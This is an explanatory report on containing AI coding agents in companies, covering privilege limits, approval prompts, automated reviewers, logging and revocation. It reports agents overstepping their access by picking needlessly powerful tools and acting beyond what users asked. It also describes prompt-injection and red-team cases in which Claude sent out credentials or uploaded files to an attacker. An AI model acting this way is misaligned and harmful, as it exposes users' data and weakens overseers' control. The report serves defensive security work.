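The same user's agent later reads a stranger's instruction to collect private code and publish it. The system blocks it from publishing, and the budget runs out after the agent has borrowed access to eight private repositories. The agent keeps access to each for at least 11 minutes, which is ample time to read it. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that a disclosure can take seconds, so the budget limits how much access the agent has and for how long, but not the harm it can do.

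Parkinson and colleagues chose these numbers to illustrate the idea, and a short simulation produced the example. The paper reports no experiments. The design assumes that the system knows every credential the agent can reach, so a forgotten key file would make the accounting wrong. Because a session that has read private data can't publish anything, an engineer who wanted to move private code into a public project would need an exception.

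### Do agents choose less privilege when they can see it?

Parkinson and colleagues take their figure for agents choosing needlessly powerful tools from *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026). Each of that paper's 544 simulated scenarios offers three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, any of which can do the job. The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error. A second call would succeed, but many models switched to a more powerful tool instead. GPT-5.2 chose a more powerful tool in 5 scenarios before any failure, in 13 after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two.

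Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably keep it from choosing excessive privilege, and training aimed specifically at privilege worked better. Refusal training cut one small model's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but that model then chose excessive privilege in 60.7% of scenarios, up from 50.4%.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same scenarios on eight models. They added a label to each tool that gave its type of access and a cost from 1 to 10, but they enforced nothing. They also tried an instruction to use the least privilege and to retry at the same level after a failure. These are the results for Qwen3.5-397B, which improved the most:

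| Help given to the model | Used a powerful tool before trying every ordinary one | Used a powerful tool at any point | Finished without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The labels halve the rate in the second column but barely change the third. With labels, the model usually tried each of the three ordinary tools once and then used a powerful one anyway. Labels showing an irrelevant fact, the tool's response time, didn't reduce the problem on any model, so the information about privilege did have some effect.

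Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely chose a powerful tool, but it finished only 19.9% of the tasks. It typically tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. That is safe, but it returns the task to a person, who would only have to run the same tool again.

The tools were simulated, and results for some models varied a lot between the two studies. Llama-3.1-8B chose excessive privilege in 55.9% of scenarios in one study and 12.9% in the other. Companies now have newer models. Still, fixing a failing test involves a lot of failed commands, the condition that led most of these models to choose more privilege. Labels and instructions take little effort to add and are worth adding, but the engineer's company would still need to block the tools it doesn't want the agent to use.

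### How Anthropic limits the damage

In *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic writes that better training and safeguards have made agents less likely to fail, while wider access keeps increasing the damage a failure could do. The company therefore tries to restrict what an agent can do before it tries to influence what the agent chooses to do.

The restrictions depend on the product. In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers, from which it can't reach the user's computer. Claude Code runs on the developer's machine, where its optional sandbox limits file writes and network access. Anthropic says this sandbox cut requests for permission by 84%, because the agent can work freely inside it.

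Claude Cowork is for office workers, who may not be able to judge whether a command is safe. It runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that contains only the folders the user has chosen. The user can make a folder read-only or prevent deletions. The user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine, which receives a limited token for each session. The company can cancel that token without cancelling the user's credentials.

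Anthropic also describes several failures, including a February 2026 exercise in which a researcher persuaded an employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt mixed ordinary setup steps with instructions to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Filters that look for a stranger's instructions were no use because the employee had supplied the prompt. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file and network access would have stopped the attack. Under the sandbox's default settings, Claude could still have read the credentials, so the network limit would have had to stop Claude from sending them out.

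The network limit failed in another case because the approved list included Anthropic's own service, which Cowork needs to function. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could give Claude an attacker's key for that service and have it upload the user's files to the attacker's account. Anthropic now also checks that each request carries the session's own token. An administrator who approves a website should therefore consider everything an agent could do there, including uploading files to a stranger's account.

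Stronger isolation has a drawback for defenders too. Security software on the employee's computer can't inspect activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, and the logs that administrators can collect afterwards don't replace live monitoring.

Anthropic is describing its own products, but its account is more convincing because it includes the failures. It found that established isolation software held up well and that the failures were in parts it had built itself. A company building its own credential broker should probably expect the same.

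### Does a useful agent need an employee's access?

Anthropic writes that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. Such access is now routine, and the company says its developers are more productive as a result. Supporters of broad access argue that an agent can't predict what it will need, so narrow permissions leave it waiting for people. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) acknowledges that narrow scopes can complicate workflows and that short-lived credentials leave agents less able to work alone. Parkinson and colleagues add that users who keep receiving permission requests will tend to approve broad access so they can get on with their work.

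A company can split an employee's job among several agents and give each only the access its task needs. One agent can run tests, another can edit code and a third can review the change. This addresses the objection that an agent doing an employee's whole job needs all of that employee's access. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives a reason to limit access this way. Organisations can trust employees with broad access partly because of professional judgement, supervision and the threat of losing their jobs, and agents don't respond to these in the same way.

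For small, well-defined jobs, the evidence favours narrow permissions. CapScope completed 68 of 75 repairs, compared with 72 with no limits, and missing permissions caused two of its failures. At that rate, a company running 1,000 such repairs a day would have about 27 that needed a person to grant a permission. That is a real burden, but a modest one compared with reviewing the other repairs. The extra running time was a few minutes of machine time and took up no staff time.

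Splitting up the work has some drawbacks. Shi and colleagues compared single agents with a team of six specialists and a coordinator. Even before they added Progent, the team completed slightly fewer tasks and fell for slightly fewer attacks, probably because its members were isolated from one another. Small agents can also combine their access if they can talk to each other, as Anthropic's incident agent did when it asked another agent to change code.

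There is much less evidence about open-ended work, such as finding out why a service is slow when the cause could be in any of a dozen systems. Anthropic doesn't compare its developers' productivity with what it would have been under narrower limits. The research systems were tested on short tasks, where someone could largely say in advance what the agent needed. A fair test would give the same agents a month of ordinary work under both broader and narrower limits and count how often people had to step in.

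Until somebody runs that test, a company could let agents read widely during an investigation while tightly limiting what they can change. Anthropic notes that an agent that can only read a database can be deployed far more broadly than one that can change live systems. This approach would suit a company that mainly fears outages or sabotage. It suits an AI developer less well, because a thief may only need to read a training recipe.

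## Approval, records and withdrawal of access

An agent with narrow permissions can still do harm, and it can do more if it is allowed to read widely during an investigation. Companies therefore also check some actions before the agent takes them, record what it does, and cut off its access when something goes wrong.

### What the employee approves

When an agent needs approval to run a command, the harness pauses and shows the command to the employee. She can allow or refuse it, and in many products she can also allow every similar command from then on.

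It is often hard to tell from a command what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a project's setup script, which looks routine but authorizes whatever code the script contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that the action itself may not contain the information an approver needs. Suppose an engineer's agent reads a confidential test result and half an hour later asks to post a summary in a chat channel. The approval prompt shows only the post, so the engineer would have to remember the earlier step to see the problem.

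The employee may also have stopped reading the prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of them, and the company later put the figure at 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them. But users reject 39% of the whole plans Claude presents for approval, so they do push back when they have something to think about. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts.

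*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao et al., 2026) surveyed software practitioners about how they handle agents' requests for approval. Of the 107 who answered, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their diligence in such surveys, so practitioners are probably less careful than these figures suggest.

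### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how well people catch a dangerous command. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what, and they worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which did not run even if approved. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with those of auto mode, Claude Code's automated reviewer.

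Auto mode blocked 937 of the commands (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. The testers caught 143 (13.6%), of which auto mode had allowed six. Adding these testers as a second check would therefore have cut auto mode's misses only from 116 to 110.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Repetition made them worse at catching these commands, but fatigue can't be the whole explanation, since they approved about five in six even when they were fresh.

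The testers had no code of their own to lose, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. Anthropic also sells the reviewer that did better, and quotes the result on its sales page, *Claude Code for Enterprise*. In a note on the announcement, Willison (2026) agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people, but points out that 11% of the commands still got through. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims, especially on prompt injection.

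People did much better in an independent experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those asked to approve each action individually blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions. The task was easier in some ways, because the prompts described each action in plain language and more than a third of the actions were overreach. Some of the overreach was also mild, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight. The two results are therefore compatible, and they suggest that people judge a short list of understandable actions moderately well but a rare technical command very badly.

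### Automated review

In the design Anthropic describes, auto mode lets the agent read files and edit the current project without review. Most other actions go to the reviewing model, which receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations or the text it has read. Withholding these makes it harder for the agent's arguments or a stranger's hidden instructions to influence the decision.

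In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but treated something the user said as permission. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who actually checks every action, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

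OpenAI built a similar reviewer for Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. Without the reviewer, each of the other 720 would have interrupted an employee. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of the refused cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three, so employees could give each question far more attention than if they had faced all 720.

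Fewer prompts don't guarantee better decisions. Yan let one group set rules for the assistant in advance. This group saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, yet approved 66.8% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40.3% in the group that saw every prompt. Perhaps they assumed their rules had already dealt with the risk. In a third group, a model handled the routine actions and referred all seven cases of overreach to the participants, who approved 46.1% of them.

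An automated reviewer also checks only some of the actions that matter for insider reach. Auto mode doesn't check the file reads that a thief would rely on. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their reviewer never examines actions inside the sandbox and doesn't guarantee security.

### Why a second person is sometimes necessary

An approval prompt goes to the employee whose access the agent is using. It can protect an honest employee from a hijacked agent if she notices something odd, but it does not stop a malicious employee from approving what she told the agent to do.

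Automated review has the same weakness by design, because the reviewer treats the user's request as evidence that an action is legitimate. OpenAI's reviewer can approve a risky action if the user has explicitly requested it. Anthropic's auto mode should never approve "hard denies", such as sending secrets outside the company, and administrators can add their own. But these rules apply only to the agent, so an employee can still run such a command herself if her permissions allow it.

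Approval restrains an employee who directs an agent only if it comes from somebody else. GitHub applies this principle to code that its Copilot agent writes. If a repository requires approvals, the approval of the employee who asked for the change doesn't count, so another reviewer has to approve it (GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*). This ensures an independent review, according to Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot coding agent tasks*. Without the rule, an employee could direct an agent to write a change and then approve it as though it were a colleague's work.

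Since September 2026, administrators have been able to let Copilot's review count as one of the required approvals, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The setting is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to certain files. In a repository that requires one approval, turning it on could remove the only human reviewer. A company might reasonably accept that for documentation but not for the files that control who has access to what.

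A second person's attention is limited too. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who receives five requests with one who receives hundreds and is tired by the time the malicious one arrives. If a colleague had to approve every one of the 720 actions in OpenAI's example, both the employee and the colleague would soon be approving actions without reading them.

Companies should require a colleague's approval only for actions that are hard to reverse or that affect people outside the employee's own work. These include changes to live systems (for which AWS made peer review mandatory after its Cost Explorer outage), changes to permissions or logging, and the release of material from a restricted compartment. The colleague needs to see the command, the original request, the agent's identity and the likely effect. Approval should lapse if the action later changes, just as GitHub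 dismisses an approval of code when somebody pushes a new commit.

### What a log must contain

A company needs a record of the agent's session as well as the receiving system's log to distinguish what an employee did from what an agent did under her account. Suppose the engineer asks her agent why a nightly export failed, and a customer table later turns up in a shared folder. The entries below are invented.

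| Time | Entry | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | engineer-417 typed "Find out why last night's export failed" | What the person asked for |
| 14:01 | coding-agent-12, copy 3, started work for engineer-417 | Which agent acted, and for whom |
| 14:02 | The agent opened a support ticket written by a customer | What text might have influenced it |
| 14:03 | The agent proposed copying the customer table to a shared folder | Who chose the action |
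| 14:03 | The automated reviewer allowed the copy | Who or what approved it |
| 14:04 | The database returned 40,000 rows | What actually happened |

The database's log might contain only the last entry, under the engineer's name. The full record shows that she asked about a failed job and that no person approved the copy. It also gives investigators a reason to search the support ticket for hidden instructions. If she had instead asked at 14:00 for a copy of the customer table, the other entries could look much the same, but they would implicate her.

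Passing work between agents can make this record unclear. Anthropic notes that a sub-agent receives the parent agent's instruction in place of the user's message. If a log labels that instruction "user", an investigator could blame the employee for words that software wrote. Each entry therefore needs a link to the task that started it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) proposes that records of exchanges between agents include both agents' identifiers, the parent task, the permissions in use and the outcome. In the Cubist dispute, such links might have shown whether the analyst or a sub-agent issued the 60 or so prompts that matter most.

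Only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments, according to a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata that Surapani and colleagues cite. Some of the others can presumably do so in a few systems.

The company should store the record where neither the employee nor the agent can change it. It should also limit who can read it, because prompts and tool results will contain confidential text and sometimes passwords, which would extend the reach of anyone who could open the log. None of this requires recording what employees do when they aren't using an agent.

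### How OpenAI runs Codex internally

OpenAI (2026), in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*, describes how the company controlled its coding agent on its own employees' computers as of May.

- **Sandbox:** Administrators allow Codex to run only in a mode that can read files or one that can also write to approved project folders. Employees can't override these requirements.
- **Approvals:** Requests to act outside the sandbox go to the automated reviewer. It can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones that the user has sufficiently authorized. Separate rules let routine commands through, such as viewing a proposed code change, and block or hold dangerous ones.
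- **Network rules:** Codex can reach expected websites, can't reach listed ones and needs approval for unfamiliar ones. Its web searches return OpenAI's stored copies of pages instead of live sites.
- **Credential storage:** Codex keeps its own login, and those for its tool connections, in the operating system's protected credential store. Employees must sign in through the company's ChatGPT workspace, so a personal account won't work.
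- **Logs:** OpenAI records users' prompts, approval decisions, tool results, use of MCP servers, and which network connections Codex was allowed or refused.

When the security software on an employee's laptop raises an alert about Codex, it can show that a process started or a file changed, but not why. An AI triage agent then reads the Codex logs for the original request, the tool calls and the approvals, and the security team reviews its analysis to decide whether the behaviour was expected, a harmless mistake or something serious.

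This is close to the record in the table above, and the compulsory company login prevents the arrangement alleged in the Accenture case, where a contractor connected a personal agent account. But OpenAI doesn't describe giving Codex its own identity at the services it uses. A repository may therefore still log Codex's actions under the employee's name, and investigators would have to match that log against the Codex log. The protected store covers Codex's own credentials but may not protect an old key file elsewhere on the laptop. OpenAI gives no figures for how often its investigators reach the right answer.

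OpenAI wrote this two months before its July incident. The company later said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that the incident showed why it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone, and that it now monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools.

### What must stop when access ends

When an employee leaves, a company normally disables her account in its central directory, which prevents new logins. Access that she or her agent obtained earlier may no longer depend on that account.

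| What may remain | Why disabling the account may miss it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Live sessions | A service may check the login only when the session starts | Ending the session at each service |
| Issued tokens | A service may accept a token until it expires without checking the directory | Cancelling access and refresh tokens, and keeping their lifetimes short |
| Scheduled jobs | The job may run under a service account or start when another system calls it | Stopping the job or giving it a new owner |
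| Sub-agents | They may hold their own tokens, perhaps at another company | Following the record of delegation and cancelling each one's access |
| Copied credentials | A key works for whoever holds it, whatever happens to the account | Replacing the key |

Stopping an agent's program may not stop the actions it has already requested. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a task that has already placed a message in another system's queue. The company successfully cancels the task, revokes its token and sees the program exit, but the other system still has the message and carries out the action later. Common standards for agents, including MCP, treat cancellation as a request to stop, so a confirmation doesn't prove that the work has ended.

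Under the proposed remedy, the company first withdraws the authority centrally so that nobody can issue new access under it. Each service that could still act then blocks anything that depends on the old authority. Finally, the company accounts for messages already travelling between services. If a service can't confirm its state, the result is "indeterminate", and a timeout never counts as success. In a small simulated test, a scheduled action still went through after cancellation alone and after central withdrawal without a block at the service, but adding the block stopped it. The test involved no real cloud providers, many of which may not offer such a block.

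Cancelling too much access is also a risk. Suppose the engineer's coding agent passed work to a test agent that a second team also uses. Shutting down everything beneath her agent would interrupt the second team, while checking only the company's own systems might miss a sub-agent elsewhere. *VERA* (2026) proposes withdrawing access only from agents that have no other valid chain of authorization, so the test agent would keep running for the second team. Zhu and Wang add that any work it had begun for the engineer should stop unless the second team's authority covers that work and this is explicitly recorded.

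When an employee leaves, there is usually time to review her agents and scheduled jobs before her last day. A compromised agent requires a faster response, and the employee may need to keep working. *Delegation Rights* (2026) argues that a user should be able to revoke an agent's authority without losing the underlying account.

OpenAI has built Control Room, a central off switch for its research systems. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that each research job has an identifier, which the software running the model checks before producing output. If a monitoring system triggers a stop, Control Room blocks the job's further requests within 35 seconds. If Control Room itself fails, every job loses access to the model.

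An agent reading 2,000 repositories an hour, as in the earlier example, would read about 19 in 35 seconds. If its token stayed valid for 15 minutes after the decision to stop, it could read all 400. Control Room only stops the model from producing output. It doesn't cancel queued actions or revoke keys that the agent has already copied elsewhere, so someone still has to work through the table.

Good records make that work much smaller. If the log shows that the agent opened four of the 400 repositories, the company needs to replace only the keys stored in those four and any the agent could reach through them. Without a log, it should assume that the agent found all 12 keys. Replacing keys does not remove what the agent has already read, and Zhou and Zhang note that a cached result can remain after access to its source is lost, so the company also has to check shared indexes and the agent's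 memory for copies.

A company can test its procedure for withdrawing access by creating an account for a fictional employee with a running agent, a scheduled job, a sub-agent and a spare key, disabling the account in the usual way, and checking what still works the next morning.
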